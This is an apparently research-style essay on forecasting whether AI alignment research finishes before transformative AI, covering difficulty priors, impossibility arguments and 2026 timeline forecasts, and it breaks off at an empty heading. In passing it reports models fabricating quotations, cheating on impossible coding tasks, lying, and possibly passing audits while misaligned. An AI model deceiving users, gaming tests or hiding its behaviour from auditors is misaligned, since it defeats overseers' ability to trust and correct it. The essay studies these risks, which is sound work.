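The lower limit no longer affects the result, so there is no need to settle what people should have thought in 2001. The failure has also raised the median from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. The chance that the next researcher-year completes the work is 1/(z ln(y/z)), or about one in 46,000. A Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.22 would give the same chance.

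The upper limit is harder to defend. Davidson recommends this kind of distribution only when there is some reason to be confident that the work will be finished by the end-point, since an arbitrary end-point makes all the probabilities arbitrary too. There is no specific reason to choose 1,000,000 researcher-years for alignment. However, the logarithm reduces the effect of a mistake, and raising the limit to 10,000,000 lowers the chance of finishing in the next researcher-year by only a third.

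Davidson warns that choosing α to fit a firm upper limit pushes a Pareto distribution's probability towards the start of the range. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the difficulty is below 1,000,000, α has to be 0.5 and the median is 40,000. If the forecaster becomes 95% sure, α rises to 0.65 and the median falls to 29,000. Learning that a huge difficulty is less likely should not by itself make alignment look so much closer to finished.

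Cotton-Barratt describes two kinds of knowledge that would make the log-uniform distribution wrong. One is knowing that part of the work is large and predictable. If alignment needs 30,000 researcher-years of routine testing as well as a discovery of unknown difficulty, the total cannot be below 30,000 and may well be just above it. The other is knowing of a slow method that is sure to work. If that method would take 300,000 researcher-years in all, the 26% probability above that figure would be concentrated at 300,000 instead.

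### Why each year adds the same chance

If cumulative effort grows exponentially, it reaches z × e^(gt) after t years, where g is the continuous growth rate. Using this as c in the formula above gives

Pr(finished by year t) = ln(e^(gt)) / ln(y/z) = gt / ln(y/z).

Each year therefore adds g/ln(y/z) to the chance of having finished, until cumulative effort reaches the upper limit. In the illustrative case, this is 0.182/4.605, or about 4 percentage points a year for just over 25 years. People do more work each year, but each researcher-year is less likely to be the one that completes the research, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cotton-Barratt obtained this result for research funding in a follow-up essay on the value of working on such problems.

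The result depends on the field continuing to grow. If it stayed at about 1,800 people, the first year would add 3.6 points and the twenty-fifth only 0.7.

The 4 points are also the chance, as seen from today, of finishing in each year. If 20 years went by without success, the chance of finishing in the next year would rise to 19%, because only a fifth of the original range would be left. This rise makes sense only if the work required really has an upper limit. With a Pareto distribution and the same growth, the chance of finishing in any year, given no success before it, stays at 17% if α is 1 and 4.5% if α is 0.25.

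Cotton-Barratt points out that the range of difficulty can hardly change the value of research by more than a factor of about ten, because only its logarithm matters. The upper limit would have to be 10²⁰ times the effort so far to lower the yearly chance in the illustrative case from 4 percentage points to 0.4. A forecaster who thinks 4 points is ten times too high must therefore doubt another assumption, such as that the problem is soluble (which gets its own probability later) or that anyone could finish it soon from here.

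Alignment may be many problems instead of one. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that in such cases each doubling of effort tends to yield about the same benefit. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. The pattern can break down when a field is nearly finished. One of his examples has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people work on all the unsolved ones at once. Under the pattern, doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the benefit from an extra unit, but in this example the benefit falls by a factor of only 1.4.

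The chance of finishing depends most on the hardest problems. In the same example, the hardest 20 problems account for about 63% of all the work, so a field could solve most of its problems on schedule and still be far from done.

### When similar projects justify a narrower curve

With a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the difficulty follows a bell curve. If m is the median and σ the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

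Pr(D ≤ c) = Φ(ln(c/m) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. To pass Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, the curve has to be wide enough that the middle two thirds of the probability runs from a twentieth of the median to 20 times the median. Anyone who draws a narrower one is claiming to know roughly what order of magnitude the difficulty is.

A good reference class could support that claim. If a dozen finished projects closely resembled alignment and had all taken between 100,000 and 400,000 person-years, giving much weight to 10 million would be unreasonable. Davidson similarly argues that a forecaster can be confident about how hard AGI is if it clearly belongs with one group of projects that were about equally hard, but should be unsure if it loosely resembles several groups that differed in difficulty.

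Alignment has no such group of comparable projects. Dearnaley estimated that it would take more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, a range of about 30,000 to 3.5 million researcher-years. If a forecaster treats that as an 80% range, the log-normal distribution has a median of about 320,000 researcher-years and puts 46% of the probability between about 100,000 and 1 million. Two projects that differ in size by a factor of more than 100 hardly justify putting that much probability near the middle of the range.

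The table compares this curve with the other distributions. In every row, people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years without finishing.

| Distribution | Median difficulty | Chance that 20,000 is enough | Chance that 1,000,000 is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 20,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 40,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 0.25 | 160,000 | 16% | 32% |
| Log-uniform up to 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15% | 0% |
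| Log-normal from Dearnaley's range | 350,000 | 4% | 28% |

The log-normal curve gives a much lower chance of finishing in the near future than the others do. At 20% growth, the chance of finishing in the coming year is 0.8%, and the chance added each year climbs to about 4% around year 19.

Davidson thinks a log-normal distribution over researcher-years could be reasonable if an end-point justifies its thin tail. He rejects a normal distribution over the date of success because, after centuries of failure, a forecaster using one would become more and more confident of success in the next year. But if cumulative effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so a log-normal distribution over researcher-years implies a normal distribution over the date of success, and his objection applies to the log-normal too.

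### Learning from work that has not finished the job

The log-uniform update cuts off every difficulty below z and scales up the rest. This is correct if researchers would have recognised success and have learned only that it hasn't happened yet. The first condition may fail for alignment, since existing methods could be good enough without anyone knowing.

Researchers usually learn more from their work than that the problem is still unsolved. Cotton-Barratt notes that even for fusion power, people can see that another $100 today won't solve the problem. He thinks this matters little for his own purpose, estimating the value of extra resources. It matters much more when there is a deadline. In the illustrative case, transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving in three years, and alignment research can finish by then only if the total work required is just above the amount already done.

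Suppose a forecaster accepts Dearnaley's judgement that alignment is less than 40% done, and so raises the lower limit to 25,000 researcher-years. At 20% growth, the chance of finishing is zero for the first five years and then rises by 4.9 percentage points a year. It reaches 15% by year 8, compared with 32% after simple truncation. Dearnaley was not completely certain, so the forecaster would do better to leave, say, 5% of the probability between 10,000 and 25,000 researcher-years. Each of the first five years then adds about one percentage point, and the chance of finishing by year 8 is 19%.

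Failure should also change how much a forecaster trusts rival distributions. Davidson gives the example of a button that makes a popping sound 80% of the time if a hidden coin landed heads, and 1% of the time if it landed tails. Someone who presses the button and hears nothing should become more confident that the coin landed tails.

Suppose an alignment forecaster in 2001 gave equal weight to two log-uniform distributions, one from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years and the other from 1,000 to 10,000,000. The first gave a 67% chance of success within 10,000 researcher-years and the second gave 25%. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the weights should be 31% and 69%. The chance of success now rises by 7.9 percentage points a year under the first distribution and 2.6 under the second, so the weighted average is 4.3, whereas the old weights would give 5.3. A forecaster who chose the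 weights today, already knowing that nobody had succeeded, should not adjust them, because that would count the same failure twice.

### A precedent from forecasts of AGI

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used this kind of reasoning to forecast AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone could reasonably believe in 2021 after 65 years cut off from AI research. This person would know how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI, but would know nothing about what AI systems could do.

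He started with Laplace's rule. If each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every possible chance is equally plausible beforehand, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Counting 64 years of failure from 1956, when the field began, gives 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, which no one who knew anything about ambitious research projects should have believed.

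Davidson's remedy was to choose the chance of success in the first trial separately, using common sense and past projects. He called the results "semi-informative priors". If the first-trial chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v is a number of "virtual successes". A small v makes the forecaster lose confidence quickly as failures accumulate. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. After many failures N hardly matters, and the distribution comes to resemble a Pareto with α equal to v.

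Davidson looked at four reference classes to choose N. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He had better data on notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. At that rate, half would still be open after about 118 years. He gave this class the least weight because he doubted that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI, though it may be a better comparison for the theoretical parts of alignment.

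He settled on a first-trial chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. With calendar years as trials, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He argued against using a single researcher-year as the trial because, in a growing field, that would concentrate the chance of success in a few particular decades, and so little knowledge couldn't justify such a specific prediction. With 1% increases, the central estimate was 8%, with a range of 2% to 15%. Defining trials by the computing power used for the largest AI system instead gave a central estimate of 15%.

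His overall answer was also 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He combined the three kinds of trial and included a chance that AGI is impossible. For the low end, he used a first-trial chance of 1/1,000, put half the weight on calendar years and assumed a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. For the high end, he used 1/100, put most of the weight on researchers and computing, and mostly counted failures from 2000 instead of 1956. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

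These figures are historical and no guide to when AGI will arrive. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do in 2021, and they have since become far more capable.

The method can still be applied to the difficulty of alignment. Suppose cumulative effort has grown 20% a year since 2001. That is about 18 increases of 1% each year, and counting each increase as a trial gives about 458 failed trials so far. Davidson converted his yearly chances into chances per 1% increase by assuming that a typical research field grows 4.3% a year. With the same conversion and one virtual success, the chance of finishing alignment within eight years is 3% if the yearly first-trial chance is 1/1,000, 8% if it is 1/300, and 14% if it is 1/100. The log-uniform distribution gives 32%.

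The answers are lower because the tail is very heavy. Even with the most optimistic of the three values, the median difficulty is about 60 million researcher-years. With the central value it is about 280 billion, which is more work than everyone now alive could do in 30 years. Davidson noticed a similar effect for AGI. If the number of AI researchers stopped growing in 2100, one version of his model would give a 28% chance that AGI takes more than a million years. Someone who chooses such a distribution has already assigned a large probability to alignment never being finished in practice, and should account for this before adding a separate probability that it is impossible.

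## Allowing for alignment that needs no further work or cannot be achieved

The distributions in the previous section all assume that some finite amount of further research would solve alignment. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt notes that a Pareto distribution assumes a problem can be solved, although some problems are impossible. When a reader asked how long to practise a Harry Potter spell before expecting it to work, he agreed that the model's estimate of the chance of success assumes that success is possible.

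The log-uniform distribution in the illustrative case has the same limitation. It also starts at the 10,000 researcher-years already spent, so it assigns no probability to the possibility that this work was enough and companies will now build aligned systems as part of making products that work.

A forecaster can give each of these cases its own lump of probability, called a point mass. In the easy case, alignment needs no further research, whenever transformative AI arrives. In the impossible case, no amount of research is enough. The smooth curve describes everything in between, so

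chance that AI is aligned on arrival = p(easy) + p(middle) × chance of finishing in time,

where p(easy), p(middle) and p(impossible) add up to 1. This is the chance of a good outcome only as far as alignment is concerned, since people could still misuse an aligned system.

In the illustrative case, the chance of finishing in time is 43.6% (calculated in a later section). If the easy case has a probability of 10% and the impossible case 15%, both chosen for illustration, the total is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.436, or about 43%. This is close to the original 43.6% because the effects of the two cases nearly cancel out. But changes in effort or timing can no longer move the total below 10% or above 85%.

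| p(easy) | p(impossible) | Chance that AI is aligned | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% to 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 43% | 10% to 85% |
| 60% | 5% | 75% | 60% to 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% | 5% to 50% |

The last two rows differ by 50 percentage points, even though they use the same growth rate, difficulty curve and arrival dates.

### Whether ordinary development might be enough

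In *Alignment will happen by default*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he is "fairly convinced", though not certain, that current methods are enough for alignment. In his experience, models get better at doing what their developers intend as companies train them harder.

One experiment he cites gave a model the role of a stock trader with an inside tip. Instructions that strongly discouraged illegal trading reduced the misbehaviour to nearly 0%. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal workings, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also argues that models were not yet clever enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody had found them plotting a takeover there.

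Several readers said that Garriga-Alonso's description of the models did not match their experience. One said that models lied to him every day, and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a PDF. Another pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when instructed to report that a task was infeasible. Garriga-Alonso tried the PDF himself and accepted that such inventions might be a kind of misalignment that is hard to remove.

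Better behaviour on these tasks would not address the main worry of Hubinger, Leike and Greenblatt, which is about models far more capable than people. Transformer quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He thinks problems are especially likely as AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they will have many more options, including hiding what they do.

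Garriga-Alonso's view doesn't quite fit the easy case either, since he seems to think the remaining difficulty is low rather than zero. He wants researchers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment", and he told Hubinger that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. If the difficulty were 15,000 researcher-years, for example, the field would finish in a little over two years at 20% growth. A forecaster who agrees with him should therefore put some probability at the low end of the middle case.

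Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, explained his reasoning in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, an interview with Vals. He thinks current systems have flaws but are "in the right basin", like a marble on the side of a bowl that will roll to the bottom if nothing knocks it out.

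He means that AI systems that reflect on and improve themselves without outside interference will probably end up with good values. So he still expects further work, though AI would do much of it. He also calls the remaining 5–8% risk unacceptable and worth more effort to reduce.

By the time of The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode recorded later in 2026, his estimate was below 5%. He divided what was left among five dangers. Only one was that he is wrong about where the bowl leads, and the others included catastrophic misuse of biology and a military first strike.

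His 5% does not imply a p(easy) of 95%, because people might survive AI that is not aligned and because he has a different idea of success. He wants AI systems to be able to go against their creators' opinions, and he does not want humans to keep control of the distant future. Such an AI might be good, but it would not reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, so this calculation counts some futures he would welcome as failures.

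Dalrymple's evidence is hard for others to check because it comes largely from long conversations with models, and he admits that he cannot transfer it to other people. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, Gabriel Alfour told him that Claude Opus was very deceptive, both in conversation and when writing code, and that giving it more power would go terribly. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams, and who will improve with practice.

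An older estimate fits the definition of the easy case better. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned if researchers simply kept adding data and computing power and using whatever seemed to work. He wrote in 2020, before most of the evidence from language models was available, so a reader who finds that evidence encouraging could reasonably choose a higher figure.

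### Whether alignment might be impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for years that nobody can control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem known to be unsolvable. He collects impossibility results from many fields and concludes that a solution to AI control would mean several established results are wrong. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on whether controlling AI requires solving those problems in their unsolvable form.

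Rice's theorem, from 1953, proves that no procedure can examine every possible computer program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some given property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AGI and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour on all possible inputs. But engineers only have to judge the programs they might use. They can write programs in a way that makes a proof possible, and reject any that lack one.

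Dalrymple's former research programme takes this approach. It would keep an untrusted AI in a sealed environment and release only software proven to meet its specification. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he estimates that work amounting to 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually be specified tightly enough for a method like this. That would be very useful, but it would leave most of the economy to systems without such proofs.

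A system can also be safe even if nobody can prove that it is. The paper on unverifiability itself makes this point with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Unverifiability is a problem for a regulator who wants safety certified, but it does not show that a safe system is impossible to build.

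*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably become impractically slow to check as networks grow, though particular networks may still be feasible to check. The paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions and denies only that this leads to general guarantees.

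Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable has a similar limit, which he and Mario Brcic describe in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). The proof uses self-referential commands, such as an order to disobey that same order, to rule out explicit control, in which a machine carries out every command exactly as given. It would also rule out controlling another person, or oneself. The survey leaves open whether people could control AI in looser ways, such as by giving it aims that match their own.

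The right p(impossible) therefore depends on what "finished" means. If it means a mathematical guarantee for any superintelligence in any situation, p(impossible) should be close to 100%. If it means that AI systems could run a company's alignment research for a year without misleading anyone, these theorems have little bearing on the estimate. A forecaster might still choose 15% because they suspect that people can never supervise a much smarter mind well enough, but that would be a judgement rather than a result from computer science.

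"Impossible" also has to mean impossible with any amount of time and work. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, told reporters that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. If he is right and companies fail to build it, alignment was still possible. The same is true if alignment would take a century and transformative AI arrives in eight years.

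The middle case already covers research that finishes too late, and in the illustrative case gives this a 56% chance. Someone who puts 15% on "impossible" while thinking of research that is too slow counts part of that risk twice. If 10 of the 15 points were for research that needs a century, they would belong in the middle case. The highest possible chance of success would then be 95% instead of 85%, though reaching it might mean delaying AI for a very long time.

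Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers were assigning odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These odds can't be used as p(impossible), because they combine cases where alignment research could never succeed with cases where companies didn't finish the research or didn't use it. Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", which suggests that most of the probability belongs in the middle case, where alignment is achievable but needs more work.

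### How failure should change the estimate

If people keep working and don't succeed, they should gradually take impossibility more seriously. Let q be the probability that alignment is impossible, and let F be the chance that the work would have succeeded by now if it were possible. After a failure, the probability of impossibility becomes

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − F)).

In the illustrative case, the probability q that alignment is impossible is 15%, and there is no chance that it needs no further work. If alignment is possible, the chance of finishing within eight years is about 32%. If eight more years pass without success, the probability of impossibility rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.68), or about 21%. The rise is modest because failure over those eight years was likely even if alignment is possible.

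The rise in the probability of impossibility would be larger for someone who had expected quick success. With a Pareto distribution and a shape parameter of 1, the chance of finishing within eight years is 77%, and failure to do so would raise the probability of impossibility to 43%. With the log-normal curve based on Dearnaley's comparison with steam engines and rockets, the chance of finishing is about 11%, and failure would raise the probability of impossibility to 17%.

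Over longer periods, the result depends mostly on the assumed upper limit on difficulty. In the illustrative case, the probability that alignment is impossible would be 46% after 20 years of failure and about 95% after 25, because by then the field would have covered almost the whole range up to 1,000,000 researcher-years. If the limit were 10,000,000, the probability after 25 years would be 34%. A forecaster who had seen 25 years of failure should therefore question the limit before concluding that alignment is impossible.

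The 15% is today's estimate, so it already accounts for past failure. The 2001 forecaster, who expected a 50% chance of success by now if alignment was possible, would have had to start at about 8% to reach 15% today. Cotton-Barratt advises people simply to make their best estimate from what they know now.

### Success that nobody notices

This way of updating assumes that people would recognise success, which conflicts with the easy case, where alignment needs no further work. If people always recognised success, p(easy) would have to be zero today, because they still say alignment is "not solved yet". If they don't always recognise it, hearing this every year is no evidence against the easy case.

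With the original 10%, 15% and 75%, eight more years without a recognised success would raise p(easy) to 13% and p(impossible) to 20%, and lower p(middle) to 67%. We would become more confident both that the problem is already solved and that it is insoluble, because neither case would lead to an announcement, so eight years without one are more likely in either case than in the middle case.

Any value of p(easy) also implies a probability, u, that success would go unnoticed. The forecaster of 2001 put half of the probability on difficulties below 10,000 researcher-years. Leaving aside the impossible case, the probability that alignment has already succeeded is now u/(1 + u). A p(easy) of 10% therefore implies that u is one in nine. If u were one half, p(easy) would be 33%. The exchange between Dalrymple and Alfour suggests that u may be fairly high, since they knew the same models well and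 could not agree on whether something important had already gone right.

The behaviour of more capable systems is better evidence about the easy case than the passage of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next much more capable model has a 90% chance of passing a demanding audit in the easy case and a 60% chance otherwise. A pass would raise p(easy) only from 10% to 14%, while a failure would lower it to 3%. If misaligned models are good at behaving well during audits, as Hubinger fears, the 60% should be higher and a pass would be even weaker evidence for the easy case.

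### Why the best plan often stays the same

In an appendix to their model of spending on AGI safety, Cook and Corlouer divide the possibilities into three worlds. In World A, AGI goes well whatever anyone does. In World B, people can affect the outcome. In World C, AGI goes badly whatever anyone does. They tell users to assume they are in World B when filling in the model, because the other two worlds do not change the best spending schedule.

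The mixture formula multiplies a plan's effect on the chance of finishing in time by the probability of the middle case. Suppose one plan raises the chance of finishing in time by 10 percentage points and another by 5. If the middle case has a probability of 75%, they raise the overall chance that AI is aligned by 7.5 and 3.75 points. At 35%, as in the third row of the table, they raise it by 3.5 and 1.75. The first plan has twice the effect either way, so a funder choosing between them doesn't need to know how likely the easy and impossible cases are.

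The funder does need to know p(middle) when comparing alignment research with other causes. Garriga-Alonso suggests that people who no longer worry about alignment could work on animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds or defences against bioterrorism. If p(middle) is 35% instead of 75%, alignment research is worth less than half as much, and one of these might be a better use of the money.

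The ranking can also change when the options include delaying AI or never building it. In World C, not building AGI is the only way to avoid the bad outcome, while in World A a delay only postpones the benefits. Cook and Corlouer's result does not cover this choice, because their model takes the arrival date as given. The first two rows of the table give almost the same chance that AI is aligned, 44% and 43%, but only the second includes a 15% chance that transformative AI would be misaligned however long people waited to build it.

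## Choosing a probability distribution for AI arrival

The calculation also needs a probability distribution for when transformative AI arrives. Most forecasters publish only a median and perhaps one or two other points, and they forecast different milestones, so their dates can't be used directly.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and in which year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

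The AI Futures Project is a small group that mainly forecasts when AI will take over AI research. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "automated coder", an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. By November, the whole group thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A superhuman AI researcher should be at least as hard to build as an automated coder, so Lifland's view had apparently moved by more than two years since April.

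Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. It called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of about 1,800 people on each of two questions: when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, and when the first general one will be. The criteria for the general system are demanding and include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. Longterm Wiki also lists high scores on tests of knowledge and coding and the ability to assemble a complicated model car.

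| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047 | Not stated | Same |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Not stated | Unclear whether slowdowns count |
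| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Not stated | Same |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | As fast as technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | Not stated | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | After 2028 | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | None stated |
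| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 to August 2028 | 25% by September 2026, 75% by November 2029 (with the earliest median) | None |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First general AI | November 2030 to October 2032 | 25% by October 2028, 75% by June 2045 (from October 2025) | None |

The Metaculus medians are ranges because readings from around mid-2026 differ. The quartiles for the first general AI come from an older Metaculus forecast, whose median was June 2033. Manifold's "expected" year of 2036 for the same question is an average, which a few very late dates can make much later than the median.

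### Removing the conditions

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Since the panel gives that an 80% chance, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057, so using 2050 as the median would be about seven years too early.

These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are each the median of many experts' answers, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. The remaining 20% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) runs to the end of 2199 and in August 2025 showed only a 1.4% chance of a later date, so its forecasts need no such correction.

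The AI Futures Project's forecasts use a different condition. In August its forecasters agreed to predict what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates exclude delays from government restrictions and voluntary pauses, including pauses that follow visible alignment failures. Until then, their published notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

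Anyone using such a forecast has to adjust it for the slowdowns it leaves out. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date, the chance falls to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

Forecasts also go out of date as time passes without the event. If F(t) is the original chance of arrival by time t, and nothing has arrived by time s, the chance becomes

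Pr(T ≤ t, given T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

One Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI gave a 25% chance of arrival by 23 September 2026 and a median of 3 September 2027. If no such system arrived by 23 September 2026, only the other 75% of the probability would remain, and the median would move 13 months later, to about October 2028, even if nobody had learned anything else.

### Matching the milestone to the difficulty

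The arrival forecast has to match the difficulty estimate, because different meanings of "finished" have different deadlines. For example, pairing the arrival date of an automated coder with the difficulty of making superintelligence safe would set the research deadline too early.

The earlier table of definitions gives a 10% chance of finishing the work for safe superintelligence within five years. If an automated coder arrives in five years but superintelligence takes ten, the correct figure for finishing before superintelligence arrives is 20%.

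The opposite mistake makes alignment look too easy. Someone who plans to hand alignment research over to AI needs methods ready by the time AI can do that research, which may be long before AGI meets the panel's definition. With the hand-over difficulty from the same table, the chance of finishing by 2050 is about 95%, but if AI can take over the research in four years, the chance of finishing in time is only 16%.

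A forecaster can turn a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another by adding a distribution for the gap between them. Halstead does this for "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He starts from simulated gaps between the automated coder and this milestone, and caps each one at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. The cap allows for AI speeding up the production of its own hardware, which his model leaves out. He also sets a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of cases, because some steps of the research might not be possible to speed up.

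None of the milestones in the table is quite transformative AI. The panel came closer when it estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, while the panel's AGI answers imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by then. Both figures could be right, because AI might transform the world without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. The 35% is also an average, while the AGI figures are medians, which are less affected by a minority with extreme views.

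### Fitting a curve to two points

Cook and Corlouer ask users of their model for two points on the timeline distribution, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, and fit a log-normal distribution to those points. The curve has the same form as the one for difficulty. σ sets its width, but m is now the median number of years until arrival.

Suppose the forecast gives a chance p₁ of arrival within t₁ years and p₂ within t₂ years. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that have shares p₁ and p₂ below them. Then

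σ = ln(t₂/t₁) / (z₂ − z₁) and m = t₁ × e^(−z₁σ).

For the expert panel, it is best to remove the condition before fitting the curve. Counting from 2026, the panel gives a 20% chance within 13 years and a 40% chance within 24. The corresponding z-values are −0.842 and −0.253, so σ is 0.613/0.588, or about 1.04, and the median m is about 31 years, which is 2057. The curve gives 58% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, close to the panel's 60% and 80%, neither of which was used in the fit.

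But the same curve gives only a 1.2% chance of AGI within three years and about a 1 in 2,000 chance within one. The panel didn't state either figure; both come from the log-normal formula, which always starts at zero and rises slowly at first. A straight line from zero today to 20% in 2039 would fit that first point equally well and give 4.6% within three years.

A probability distribution that nearly rules out early AI arrival makes the overall estimate too optimistic, because early arrival leaves alignment research the least time to finish. In the illustrative case, the chance of finishing within three years is only 12%. Cook and Corlouer noticed a similar problem in a second version of their model, where the best spending schedule was fairly sensitive to the chance of AGI in the next few years. They expected that giving those years more probability would raise the best initial rate of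 spending.

The choice of points also matters, because curves with the same median can give different chances of early arrival. Cook and Corlouer fitted two curves with a median of 2030, one using a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 as its other point and one using a 75% chance by 2040. Counting from 2022, the first curve gives an 8% chance of AGI within three years and the second gives 21%.

If both points are late in the distribution, the fit can put too much probability on the near future instead. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, about 3.4 and 8.4 years after his August forecast. A log-normal fitted to these points gives a 29% chance within the first year. He may have believed that, but his two figures don't imply it.

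The simplest remedy is to ask for the near-term probability directly. If a forecaster who uses the panel's curve thinks there is a 5% chance that everyone is underestimating how close AGI is, they can spread that 5% over the next three years and give the fitted curve the other 95%. This raises the chance of arrival within three years from 1.2% to about 6%.

### How wide the distribution should be

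A fitted curve can also be too narrow because it inherits the assumptions of the model behind the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this criticism of the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Someone unsure about that parameter should include both dates in the distribution.

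The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on task length. In August it added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simpler version of the programmer method before he chose his inputs.

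Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he widened the distribution by hand, lowering the chances to 60% and 80%. This roughly doubled the chance that an automated coder arrives after January 2035. The adjustment seems sensible because the model might be wrong in ways its simulations can't show, even if the size of the adjustment is a guess.

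### Combining forecasters who disagree

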